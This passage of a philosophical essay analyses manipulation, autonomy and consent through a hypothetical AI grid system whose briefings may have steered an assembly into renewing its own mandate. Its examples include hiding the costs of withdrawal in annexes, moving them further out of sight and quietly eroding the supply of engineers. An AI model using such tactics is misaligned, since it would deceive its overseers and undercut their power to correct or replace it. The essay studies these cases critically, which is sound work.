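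Intuitions about the wife do not resolve the dispute. Khader (2020) observes that some feminist theorists take a woman who reflectively endorses submission to show that traditional lives can be autonomous, while others think any theory that counts her as autonomous must be wrong. Killmister objects, more damagingly, that Stoljar never explains how a false or oppressive belief undermines self-government. If freedom from such beliefs is just part of the definition of autonomy, the theory classifies the wife as non-autonomous without explaining what has gone wrong with her. Friedman offers a compromise in which autonomy comes in degrees. The wife can pass the threshold if deference reflects what she cares about most deeply, but she is less autonomous than a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

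Neutrality matters particularly in the assembly because the members are voting on whether to defer to the system. A theory that disqualified members for being too deferential would remove many of the votes on one side. Benson's example of the physician's wife nevertheless illustrates a real danger. A member might vote to renew because two years of fluent expert prose have convinced her that people like her have no business judging such matters. Excluding her for that view would be partisan, but her vote is weak evidence of what she would want if she took her own judgement seriously. Under Oshana's requirement, the assembly can investigate whether it could still end the mandate next year and keep essential services running, without assessing anyone's values.

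### Shifts that go unnoticed

Christman's test compares a value with its history, which AI systems may make unusually hard to recover. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that decision-support systems can change people's values without them noticing. They propose that a change in values is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits who she is.

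One cited experiment asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased towards one side. Their posts leaned towards the model's position, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% detected the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it contradicted that opinion. In another experiment, people who had classified medical images with help from a biased AI kept making more errors than an unassisted group after the researchers removed the AI.

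These results show that people can absorb a slant without noticing it, and that the effect can outlast the assistance at least briefly, but not that anyone's core values changed. The researchers in the image study tested only one unaided task afterwards, and Buijsman and colleagues postulate that such effects build up into lasting value shifts. If they are right, the damage would be harder to undo than a loss of skill. People can often regain a skill by working without the system, but someone who has taken on an inauthentic value may not know it and may resist giving it up.

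A shift the driver did not notice can still pass Christman's test, because the test depends on how he would react to an adequate description of how his trust arose. That description would be hard to get. The assembly could learn from logs which briefings he opened and in what order, but not which of them influenced him or what he would have thought otherwise. If it asked the system for the missing information, the system would again be supplying the material for the review.

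The phrase "in principle" also makes the awareness condition hard to apply. If a change passes whenever a researcher with all the logs could explain it to the driver, few changes fail the condition. If the driver has to be able to notice the change unaided, many ordinary values fail it as well, since people seldom know where their tastes came from.

It is also unclear who gets to say whether the driver would be alienated. A reviewer of Christman's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that someone who has never examined her life can pass a purely hypothetical test, and that other people can then judge on her behalf whether she would be alienated. This conflicts with Christman's view that citizens should speak for themselves. The conflict is worse when influence goes unnoticed, because whoever holds the logs may be able to predict the driver's reaction better than he can. The reviewer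 would require at least some actual reflection. The driver would then have to go back through the briefings himself, including the annexes, and decide whether he still trusts the system as much.

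## What makes an influence manipulative, with or without intent

Christman's test works only if nobody manipulates the driver's reflection, so it depends on what counts as manipulation. Philosophers generally agree that manipulation is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, but many harmless influences are neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who has failed to argue Tonya out of a plan. He might now exaggerate the plan's drawbacks, make her feel guilty, nag her, undermine her confidence in her own judgement, or fix her attention on the part that frightens her. People call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common. They are far milder than what the dean did to Beth, which makes them a better guide to what might have happened in the assembly.

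### Bypassed reason and hidden influence

One proposal is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would do this if it worked as well as people imagine, but none of Irving's tactics bypasses Tonya's reasoning so completely. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives. The candidate's plan depends on their reasoning, because they have to infer from his speeches that he shares their values.

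Widening the definition to cover every non-rational influence would make it too broad. It would include graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, and the suit a candidate wears to a job interview, which is little evidence of how she usually works. Jason Hanna suggests a middle course, on which manipulators intentionally use non-rational means that worsen the target's deliberation. This fits many cases, but it requires a standard of good deliberation. The standard could be the facts, the target's own beliefs or her interests, and these can lead to different verdicts.

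Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their definition fits misdirection and framing well, and it explains why manipulation threatens autonomy, since people cannot reflect critically on an influence they have not noticed. The definition remains popular in research on AI. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective hidden from them.

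Guilt trips and nagging are counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden, because they are obvious. Suppose the grid system had also sent every undecided member a message each evening with the story of a family who lost power under the old control room. The members would have known what the messages were for, and some might have given in anyway. Radim Bělohrad replies that manipulators hide their intentions, even if the influence is visible. But a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the intention behind it.

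### Trickery and pressure

In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what is most relevant to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago is the model manipulator because he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. The ideals that matter are the manipulator's own, just as whether someone is lying depends on what they believe to be true. On this account, a man who spreads a panic he sincerely shares is not manipulating anyone, even if the panic is unreasonable.

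Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient remains unconvinced but takes it to stay on good terms. This isn't trickery, because the doctor really would be upset. Many people place manipulation between persuasion and coercion, where this kind of pressure falls. But Iago manipulates Othello without such pressure, and most philosophers who discuss pressure say only that it is one form of manipulation. Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers both but doesn't explain why they belong together.

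Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, that is, against her own judgement of what is best. On this account, trickery and pressure are both ways of getting someone to make a mistake. An assembly member fits this description if she votes for renewal just to stop the evening messages, while still thinking that withdrawal is wiser.

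Other people seem to give in to pressure without making a mistake. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Taylor, who hates drinking but joins in to keep a cheap room in a fraternity house. If Taylor thinks the room is worth it, he has not acted against his judgement. Noggle would then have to say that Taylor's housemates offered him a bad bargain but did not manipulate him, which some people will find hard to accept.

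### Not caring whether people see their reasons

Klenk thinks the common factor is a kind of negligence. A manipulator chooses whatever method works, rather than choosing one because it will help the other person see her reasons, as a persuader does. Klenk compares this to bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, where the speaker does not care whether what he says is true.

His formal definition uses two conditionals:

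1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
2. The method the influencer chose would reveal reasons to the target.

An influence is manipulative if it violates either conditional. This covers nagging, guilt trips, and people who sulk, without planning to, until they get their way. It also covers a cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level because customers then buy more of it. The manager is hard to describe as a trickster, since he wants his customers to choose well.

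The definition is very broad. It seems to count the job candidate in her suit as a manipulator, along with any parent who just wants a small child to go to bed. Klenk accepts that parents and lovers often manipulate, but says this is not always wrong.

One of Klenk's own examples raises a more serious difficulty. A politician who doesn't care about the environment gives voters sound arguments for protecting it, because she has found that sound arguments win their votes. Klenk counts her as a manipulator. But if her arguments had not revealed reasons, they would not have worked on these voters, and she would have tried something else, so she seems to satisfy both conditionals. She is still a manipulator under the informal idea behind them, because she does not care about revealing reasons for its own sake. But applying that idea requires knowing her motives, which are harder to observe than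 her methods.

### Good reasons and selected truths

Gorin had already argued that people can manipulate others with good reasons alone. In his example, a candidate named Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gases, which she knows will not win an election. She finds out which other policies are most popular, argues for them persuasively, wins, and then aggressively pursues environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks Green manipulated the voters even if the popular policies were also the right ones, in which case the voters had good reasons for what they did and acted on those reasons.

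One could reply that the voters lacked an important fact, namely what Green really cared about. Another of Gorin's cases is harder to explain this way. A man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time. To earn your trust, he gives you nothing but sensible advice and sound arguments until then. He has to leave the country before he can tell the lie, so you never come to any harm. If you later read his journal, Gorin says, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along. Likewise, two years of accurate forecasts from the grid system would look the same whether they were honest service or preparation for something else.

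Selecting among truths is a more common technique. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, defines a kind he calls rational manipulation, which occurs when:

1. the persuader aims to convince someone of a claim;
2. she believes the claim is true and justified;
3. she knows a fact that the other person might take as important evidence against it;
4. she deliberately leaves the fact out, for fear that it would mislead him;
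5. he has no compelling reason to expect her to do so.

Breakey does not consider it manipulative merely to emphasise the strongest evidence, since nobody has time to mention everything. That excuse is weaker in long discussions and repeated communications, however, and burying a fact in the fine print is manipulative if the purpose is to suppress it. This closely resembles what happened in the assembly, where the cost of ending the mandate appeared only in annexes for two years.

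The fifth condition depends on how the assembly commissioned the briefings. Jurors know that lawyers may have to withhold some kinds of evidence, and customers know that salespeople are there to sell. The members had a similar warning if they knew that the system was arguing for its own renewal, but not if they had asked for neutral advice. Breakey also applies a "sunlight test", which a practice fails if it would not work with the other person's knowledge and consent. If each summary had carried a note that it omitted the costs of withdrawal in case members gave them too much weight, many members would have gone straight to the annexes.

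### Attention and the defence of nudges

What someone hears can mislead her without giving her any false beliefs. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and truthfully tells you about recent crashes. Noggle's early account covers this case because it includes an ideal for attention, which people violate when they dwell on something less relevant to the choice.

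Relevance can be hard to judge. The patient on dialysis at home, who appears at the start of every briefing, is certainly relevant to a vote about the grid. But part of the members' job is to decide how much weight to give her against the engineers' power to overrule the system, so anyone who says she received too much attention has already taken a position on the vote. The complaint about the annexes is stronger, because the cost of ending the mandate matters to a decision about ending it, whatever the members value.

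The system's defenders could reply that something has to come first in a briefing. People who favour nudges often argue this way. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use "nudge" to mean a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone deliberately introduces to help people choose better. A doctor has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. If people will be influenced anyway, it may seem harmless to influence them for the better.

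The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes Jones, who is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he cannot avoid bumping into people. He takes the opportunity to shove a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse the shove.

The reply shows that the nudge defence is incomplete, but it doesn't show that all deliberate framing is wrong. Gorin describes a doctor who has already decided not to give a 90-year-old woman a treatment she wants. To get her to refuse it, he tells her that 10% of patients die, rather than that 90% survive. Another doctor might use the same framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make a decision that fits the patient's own considered judgements. Gorin thinks both doctors manipulate their patients, but that the second does nothing wrong. Each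 briefing had to follow some order, but it didn't have to be the same order for two years. The dialysis patient could have come first one week and the engineers the next.

### Influence that nobody intended

It is unclear whether the grid system does anything on purpose, as Jones does when he shoves his rival. The Stanford entry describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps whichever ones produce more of some behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. The algorithm might settle on features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Training objectives can reward influence in a similar way.

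Some philosophers would say that an AI system's influence on preferences is not manipulation without intent, while others would say that manipulation doesn't require intent. A compromise might be that algorithms manipulate only in a looser sense, or that the manipulation consists in the designer's failure to take enough care.

Human cases suggest that manipulation does not require full, conscious intention. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks neglect her. Joan is plausibly trying to make them feel guilty, although she does not consciously intend to. Young children also manipulate their parents, apparently without elaborate plans.

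Carroll and colleagues use a less demanding notion of intent for AI systems. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This implies nothing about consciousness or moral status. In Ashton's version, which they report, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it and benefits from it. Checking this usually requires access to the system's internal model of the world, which is often implicit. Researchers can also check whether a system adapts. If members began reading the annexes and the system then moved the cost of ending the mandate to a technical supplement that nobody opened, that would look more like planning than coincidence.

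Intent is one of four components into which Carroll and colleagues divide AI manipulation. They find a difficulty with each:

- **Incentive:** influencing people increases the reward a system receives in training. But a system may never learn to act on an incentive, and an untrained system with random settings could, very occasionally, manipulate by chance.
- **Intent:** the system reliably acts on its incentives, as part of a plan. Researchers have no agreed way to measure this. A definition without it, however, would cover a covert and harmful act that a system tried once while exploring.
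- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. They may also be mistaken about how it works, and asking whether it changed them tends to prompt a yes.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves people worse off. This requires a judgement about what is good for them and what would have happened otherwise. Influence that benefits people can also seem manipulative, as when a government registers more organ donors by making donation the default.

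Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call an influence persuasion if people know about it and assent to it, and coercion if people know about it but do not assent. That would make the evening messages coercive, which seems too strong. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies three of the components to the wording of the Act. It is more cautious, treating covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that sometimes backfires.

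### Influencer or target

In defining manipulation, Klenk and Breakey focus on how the influencer chooses what to say, as Noggle did in 1996. Definitions based on bypassed or worsened reasoning focus more on what happens to the target. Susser and colleagues' definition, hidden influence, involves both because it also requires intent by the influencer.

One of two identical briefings can therefore be manipulative while the other is not. If two systems both open with the dialysis patient, one because she is the clearest way to explain an outage and the other because she wins votes, only the second is negligent in Klenk's sense, even though members would have the same experience reading either briefing. A definition based only on the members' experience would also cover a clerk who left the costs out by accident.

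Whether the votes are the members' own depends more on what happened to the members than on how the system chose its words. A badly distorted comparison skews their judgement whether it came from a schemer, a clerk or an optimisation process. How the system chooses its words matters more for whether the assembly should trust the next briefing. Whether manipulation cancels the permission a vote gives is a further question.

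### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

The drafters of the EU's AI Act also had to decide which influences to ban. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if all of the following are also true:

1. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
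2. As a result, they make a choice they would not have made otherwise.
3. The choice causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, interpret this wording fairly broadly. They list misdirection, or drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another, among the subliminal techniques. They also cover influences that people notice but cannot resist, so the evening messages would not be exempt merely for being obvious. They cite European consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion.

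No human has to intend the manipulation. The guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues and give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data. But the ban does not apply to incidental manipulative behaviour as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm.

The ban comes closest to the view that manipulation makes people's reasoning worse. Subliminal techniques resemble hidden influence and deceptive techniques resemble trickery, but in every case the technique must impair the ability to make an informed decision. Unlike most of the philosophical definitions, the ban also requires significant harm, which excludes a good deal. It would not cover Gorin's false friend, because his advice improved your decisions. It would cover a change in what people want only if the change led, or was likely to lead, to a harmful choice.

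Critics have pointed to other gaps. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that systems whose output is accurate but misleading will probably fall outside the ban, partly because the word "purposefully" suggests that someone must prove a manipulative purpose. The guidelines partly answer this by saying that accurate information can mislead and that no human intention is necessary. The paper's objection to the harm threshold is harder to answer. It notes that the guidelines focus on significant effects on health or on financial and economic interests. Assembly members who had lost their independence of mind but still had a reliable power supply would struggle to show either. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, acknowledges that the Act covers harms that accumulate over time, but doubts that it will prevent those that come from months or years of seemingly insignificant conversations with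 a chatbot.

The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025 and the guidelines are non-binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Violations can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that legislators approved amendments in June 2026 that simplify parts of the AI Act and ban "nudifier" apps but keep the Act's main provisions. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

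### Four influences on the assembly

Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, identifying the feature of an influence that people object to matters more than agreeing on a definition of manipulation. The table does this for four influences on the assembly. The evening messages are the ones imagined above, and the last column assumes that the system issues accurate forecasts only because accuracy wins votes.

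| Definition | Cost of withdrawal only in annexes | Accurate comparison with the worst winter | Evening messages about families without power | Accurate forecasts issued to win votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | No | No | No |
| Making reasoning worse | Yes, a relevant cost goes unconsidered | Yes, members overestimate the risk | Yes, if guilt crowds out other considerations | No |
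| Hidden influence | Probably, though members could open the annexes | Yes, if the choice of winter is hard to discover | No | Only the motive is hidden |
| Trickery | Yes, if the aim is to misdirect attention | Yes, if the aim is to mislead | Yes, if the aim is undeserved guilt | No |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes | No |
| Inducing a mistake | Yes, if the aim is to misdirect attention | Yes, if the aim is to mislead | Yes, if members vote against their own judgement | No |
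| Carelessness about reasons | Yes, if the system chose the layout for its effect on votes | Yes, if the system chose the winter for its effect on votes | Yes, if the system chose the stories for their effect on votes | Yes on Klenk's informal idea, doubtful on his conditionals |
| Article 5(1)(a) | Possibly, as misdirection, but only with significant harm | Possibly, as misleading presentation, but only with significant harm | Possibly, if members cannot resist, but only with significant harm | No, probably lawful persuasion |

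## Whether a manipulated choice can authorise anything

Suppose the grid system did manipulate the assembly. It kept the cost of ending its mandate out of every summary because members who saw that cost tended to support renewal less. One argument concludes that the system then has no permission to run the grid, whatever the count was:

1. A human decision authorises an AI system's power only if it exercises the human's own will.
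2. A choice produced by manipulation does not exercise the chooser's own will.
3. The system produced the assembly's choice by manipulating its members.
4. So the assembly's choice does not authorise the system's power.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Whether the manipulation produced the result depends partly on how many votes it changed. If 29 of the 80 members who voted for renewal would have voted against it after reading fair summaries, renewal would still have won by 51 to 49, and the system would have wronged 29 people without changing the outcome. With 30 such members, the vote would have been a tie.

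The count also depends on how manipulation is defined. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, reports that the political theorist Robert Goodin defined it as power exercised deceptively and against people's "putative will", meaning what they would have decided otherwise. The 35 members who supported renewal from the start read the same summaries, but the summaries did not change their decision. On Goodin's definition, the system manipulated only those converts whom a fair account would not have convinced.

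The purpose of the power to authorise makes it attractive to require that a decision exercise the person's own will. In the central example of *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022), a traveller late for a flight asks to borrow a friend's car, and her agreement releases him from his duty to her not to take it. Renzo thinks people have this power because it helps them shape their lives as they wish. If the traveller had manipulated her into agreeing, the power would have served his plans instead of hers. But Renzo adds that consent also serves the person who receives it, who needs to know what he may do without wronging anyone. That interest favours rules that make permission easy to recognise, even if they sometimes treat a choice as valid consent when it was not fully the chooser's own.

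### Authority that belongs to an office

Under election rules, a vote counts as much as any other even if the voter believed a false leaflet. Noggle describes two American advertisements that people often cite as manipulation. One, from 1964, showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, to suggest that Barry Goldwater might start a nuclear war. The other, from 1988, attacked Michael Dukakis over a convicted murderer who committed more crimes while on leave from prison. Both candidates lost, and the winners had the full powers of the presidency.

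On this view, authority belongs to the office of voter or assembly member, and whoever holds the office exercises that authority by following the procedure. Like the simple view that any freely given approval suffices, it does not require an official to inspect people's reasons. Such an official might find manipulation mainly among their own opponents, and the losers of any close vote could ask to reopen it.

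Even the office view has to require that an official act come at least partly from the official's own will. If a minister signs a decree with a gun to his head, few people would treat the signature as a decision of the ministry. Defenders of the view therefore disagree with the argument only about how much of the official's will is needed, and they can say that manipulation, unlike a gun, usually leaves enough.

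The argument has different consequences for the renewal's legal validity, its moral legitimacy and the actual control of the grid. The renewal is legally valid, and the system's operator can rely on it, unless the assembly's statute has a provision on manipulated votes. The first premise is therefore usually false as a claim about legal authority.

The argument is strongest as a claim about moral legitimacy. As Noggle says, manipulation appears to undermine the consent on which democratic legitimacy depends. Even an operator with a valid mandate must still justify the system to a household that objects to living under it. The fact that the household's representatives chose the system is a poor justification if the system manipulated them into choosing it.

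The argument does not affect control at all. Declaring the mandate void would not put an engineer back in the control room.

### When manipulation voids consent

The usual support for the second premise comes from the ethics of consent. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation. Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, think this is true only of deception. In one of their examples, a colleague advises a doctor who needs study volunteers to put on his white coat and sit behind his desk, because patients don't like to refuse doctors. For consent to be valid, they say, a person must be able to decide, receive the relevant information, understand what she is agreeing to, decide voluntarily and indicate her agreement. They think manipulation always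 disrespects her autonomy but invalidates her consent only if it prevents one of these conditions from being met.

They distinguish three kinds:

- **Deceptive manipulation.** Bill tells Anne that his bicycle is in perfect shape, and the brakes fail on her first ride. Anne agreed to buy a working bicycle, so her consent to this sale is invalid.
- **Motivational manipulation.** A member of the Hare Krishna movement hands a passer-by a flower and then asks for a donation. She feels bad about walking on and pays, against her considered preference. But she knows what she is giving and to whom, and she could have walked on, so her consent is valid.
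- **Circumstantial manipulation.** Peter invites John to an expensive restaurant, having planned to "forget" his wallet. John pays because he would never leave a bill unpaid. Peter has wronged him by luring him there, but John understands what he is paying for, and his consent is valid too.

Mandava and Millum ask when an influence is controlling enough to make consent involuntary, and they start with threats. A threat voids someone's consent roughly when it leaves her no reasonable alternative, so that nobody would hold her responsible for complying. A threat to splash her shoes does not meet this standard.

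On this account, the evening messages about families without power left the votes valid, because the members knew what the messages were for and could vote as they liked. Moving the costs out of the summaries is more serious, even though the operator could say that the system disclosed them in the annexes. Mandava and Millum require researchers to tell people whatever they have good reason to think might settle the decision. The system moved the costs because they changed votes, so there was very good reason to think they might settle it.

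Philosophers disagree about why deception voids consent. Tom Dougherty argues that deceiving someone into sex is seriously wrong whatever the deception is about. Bromwich and Millum, in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, agree but think his explanation has very implausible implications. They separate what one person must disclose from what the other must understand, and argue that the fault lies in deceptive disclosure. If they are right, the summaries could make the vote defective even for a member who already knew the costs.

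This account does not fit some kinds of influence on the assembly well. Suppose the system had advised against replacing each engineer who retired, until renewal was the only sensible option left. On this account the votes would be valid, because the case resembles Peter's trick with the wallet. But if threats void consent by removing every reasonable alternative, it is hard to see why a system that quietly removed them should get a valid mandate.

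Slow changes in values are the other difficulty. Motivational manipulation, as Mandava and Millum define it, makes people act on desires they would reject on reflection. After two years of briefings about dialysis patients, a member may endorse her new priorities on reflection. The briefings have changed her considered preference, whereas the flower only overrode the passer-by's. The ethics of consent therefore supports the second premise well for deception, less well for pressure, and hardly at all for lasting changes in what people value.

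### When somebody else did the manipulating

The holder of the mandate may not be the manipulator. For example, a power company might hold it and use the system to run the grid without knowing that the summaries leave anything out. *Consent Under Pressure* (Millum 2013) discusses a similar case involving a threat. A man tells a woman that he will beat her up unless she gives $500 to someone else, and the recipient keeps the money, unaware of the threat. When the woman escapes and asks for it back, the recipient ought to return it, which suggests that the gift was never valid. Millum's explanation is that consent is valid only if the person with the authority to decide makes the decision herself. Here the man who threatened her made it for her, whether or not the recipient knew.

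Other cases support the opposite verdict. In *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, Enoch (2024) discusses someone who hires a bodyguard because of another person's threat, and assumes that he owes the fee. Kiener, in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, argues that the validity of consent depends on how the recipient behaves, not on the third party's coercion in itself. One difference is that the threat in Millum's case dictates the payment, whereas Enoch's client chooses a bodyguard as his own response to danger. The power company is more like the recipient of the $500, because the briefings steered members towards the decision that benefits it. The company's ignorance may clear it of blame, but it does not make the votes the members' own.

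Acting on invalid consent is not always wrong. In another of Millum's cases, the woman will be beaten unless she gets a tattoo. She explains this to the tattooist, who cannot stop the attack, and asks him to go ahead. Millum thinks her consent is invalid but the tattooist may proceed, because this is a reasonable joint decision given their options. Similarly, the company may have to keep the grid running through the winter after a manipulated vote, because hospitals need electricity. If the members learn what happened and ask it to continue until spring, it can do so without treating the original vote as a mandate for the next ten years.

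Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, reject the assumption that consent must be either valid or invalid. They write mainly about people whom a third party coerces into sex. They argue that consent given under severe coercion is at most partially valid, so it weakens the other person's duty without removing it. Acting on the consent can be permissible if there is a strong enough further reason, such as saving the victim's life, but it still wrongs her. Renzo also thinks consent can be defective but effective, leaving a duty to apologise, compensate or explain. The defect he discusses is the recipient's insensitivity to whether the other person consents, not manipulation.

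An assembly can't count a manipulated vote as half a vote, at least not without officials inspecting voters' reasons, which defenders of the office view are right to fear. But it can adjust what the mandate permits according to how much manipulation shaped the vote. A vote partly shaped by manipulation might justify keeping the grid running while the assembly looks for an alternative, but not extending the system's powers to the water supply.

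### Williams's critical theory principle

Bernard Williams's *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) takes it as an axiom that power does not justify itself. If a state coerces people and says they would be wrong to fight back, it owes them a justification. Their acceptance of that justification is not always enough, because coercion can drill people into accepting it. Williams's critical theory principle is that acceptance does not count if it "is produced by the coercive power which is supposedly being justified".

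*Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) describes the flaw in such acceptance as circularity. Williams had earlier imagined how people living under an unjust order might discover the circle, and the assembly could follow the same steps. The members believe the mandate is justified. They notice that they believe this only because of the briefings, and then that the system's standing to advise them comes from the arrangement under review. Finally, they see that the system might well recommend renewal even if renewal were unwise, for instance because its designers kept whichever briefings won votes. At that point the briefings give them no reason to believe the mandate is justified. Renewal might still be right, but they would need other grounds for it.

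It is unclear whether the principle applies to the assembly, because the system coerced none of its members. Aytac argues that the principle detects faulty reasoning and not domination, and that one can occur without the other. His example is a citizen who accepts the state because its power over other people is part of her social identity. The state's power produced her acceptance, but nobody coerced her. Aytac therefore wants to revise the principle so that it excludes only acceptance that rests on domination, including subtle forms of coercion. The assembly might pass the revised test. But the vote on renewal is supposed to be a check on the system, and it is of little use as one if the system controls it, even if nobody was coerced.

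A broader objection is that the principle condemns too much. Every lasting government runs or regulates schools, and the children who attend them later judge it as citizens. If their acceptance never counts, no established government is legitimate. Williams admits that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" coercive power.

His answer for education was to ask whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. Pupils required by law to attend mathematics lessons would not give up what they learned there. Their teachers have no obvious reason to teach false arithmetic, and the pupils can learn ways of checking the answers from the lesson itself. Teaching that the government is just is more doubtful if only people the government appoints can vouch for it. Schools that also teach pupils how to criticise the government are much less open to this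 objection.

Lasting governments can also win acceptance by governing well. In a sense their power produces that acceptance too, as the grid system's power did if members came to support it because the lights stayed on. But the outage records could persuade someone who had never read a briefing. The nurse checked those records, so she can still support the system after learning how the briefings worked. The bus driver relied entirely on the system's account of its own performance, so his support is more doubtful. The principle is plausible if it targets power over the evidence, but not if it targets every effect of power.

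Williams also thought that the considerations supporting legitimacy come in degrees, and called it "silly" to say that all non-liberal states of the past were illegitimate. So a government whose schools flatter it can still have some claim to acceptance, though a weaker one.

His test for education has the same weakness that Beth's case exposed in Christman's. If people judge the history of their beliefs by all the beliefs they now hold, almost any history passes. Williams saw this and proposed that they start from those beliefs and question them step by step, but a thorough enough influence also shapes the questions they ask.

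### Undue influence

English courts will not let a transaction stand if someone obtained consent to it by unacceptable means. They have long asked how a person's intention was produced, a phrase from an 1807 judgment. The leading modern statement is the House of Lords' decision in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001). Seven of its eight appeals concerned wives who had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. When the banks tried to take the homes, the wives said they had signed under their husbands' undue influence.

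It is hard to prove what one spouse said to another in private, so the courts use a presumption. The claimant normally has to show two things:

1. She placed trust and confidence in the other party, for example in managing her finances.
2. The transaction calls for an explanation, because the relationship and people's ordinary motives do not readily account for it.

If she shows both, the court infers undue influence unless the other side produces evidence against it. The greater her disadvantage, the more convincing the other side's explanation has to be. In a Victorian case, a father in debt persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance for his mortgages. There was no direct evidence of pressure, but the father didn't come to court to explain himself, and the children won.

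In some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the claimant does not have to prove that she trusted the other party. But the transaction must still call for an explanation. Otherwise, as Lord Nicholls pointed out, courts would presume something wrong with a child's Christmas present to a parent or a client's agreement to pay reasonable fees.

The assembly's members relied on the system for nearly all they knew about the grid, which is enough to establish trust. Renewing the mandate for two years on the same terms is like paying a solicitor's ordinary bill. Renewing it for 30 years and giving up the right to overrule the system is more like leaving the solicitor one's house. In the second case, the operator would have to show that the members had decided freely. This seems fair, because only the operator has the logs. It also reverses the burden of proof that Mele's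 negative requirement places on challengers.

Outside expert advice would help the operator's case but not settle it. Lord Nicholls noted that a person can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone's undue influence. An afternoon with independent engineers might correct every figure the members had wrong without undoing two years of dependence.

The judgment also sets out what an innocent recipient should do. A bank usually knows nothing about a customer's marriage, but whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, it must take reasonable steps to make sure that she understands the practical implications. It usually does this by getting a solicitor's confirmation that she has had advice. The bank does not have to find out whether the husband misused his influence, and the steps only reduce the risk. On this model, the power company would have to arrange independent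 advice for the members before it could rely on their vote. The wives' lawyers complained that such advice was often so perfunctory that the system was "a charade", and advice to an assembly could easily become perfunctory too. The doctrine is still developing, and the UK Supreme Court returned to it in June 2025 (Hill, 2025, *Undue Influence*).

The doctrine of undue influence applies to gifts and contracts, not votes. Extending it would be risky because cancelling the mandate could affect every household on the grid, whereas cancelling a guarantee deprives one bank of its security. The doctrine also doesn't fully support the argument, because a transaction obtained by undue influence stands until someone successfully challenges it, and a manipulated assembly may not want to.

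### Power that nobody uses

Now suppose the system never manipulated anyone. Every summary was fair and included the cost of ending the mandate. But the system could have slanted the summaries at any time, and nobody would have noticed or been able to stop it. The argument from manipulation no longer applies, since its third premise is false.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination explains why the arrangement is still troubling. As Aytac summarises it, someone dominates others by having arbitrary power over them, whether or not he uses it. The usual example in this tradition is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave does as he pleases, but only while the master stays in a good mood. Williams's conception, by contrast, seems to require that the power be exercised.

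Domination does not obviously make the members' votes less their own, because fair briefings helped them decide well. But they decided well only because the system did not use its power against them, so the vote isn't evidence that they would have resisted if it had. The remedy is to change the arrangement, for instance by commissioning half the briefings from someone else, since there is nothing to undo.

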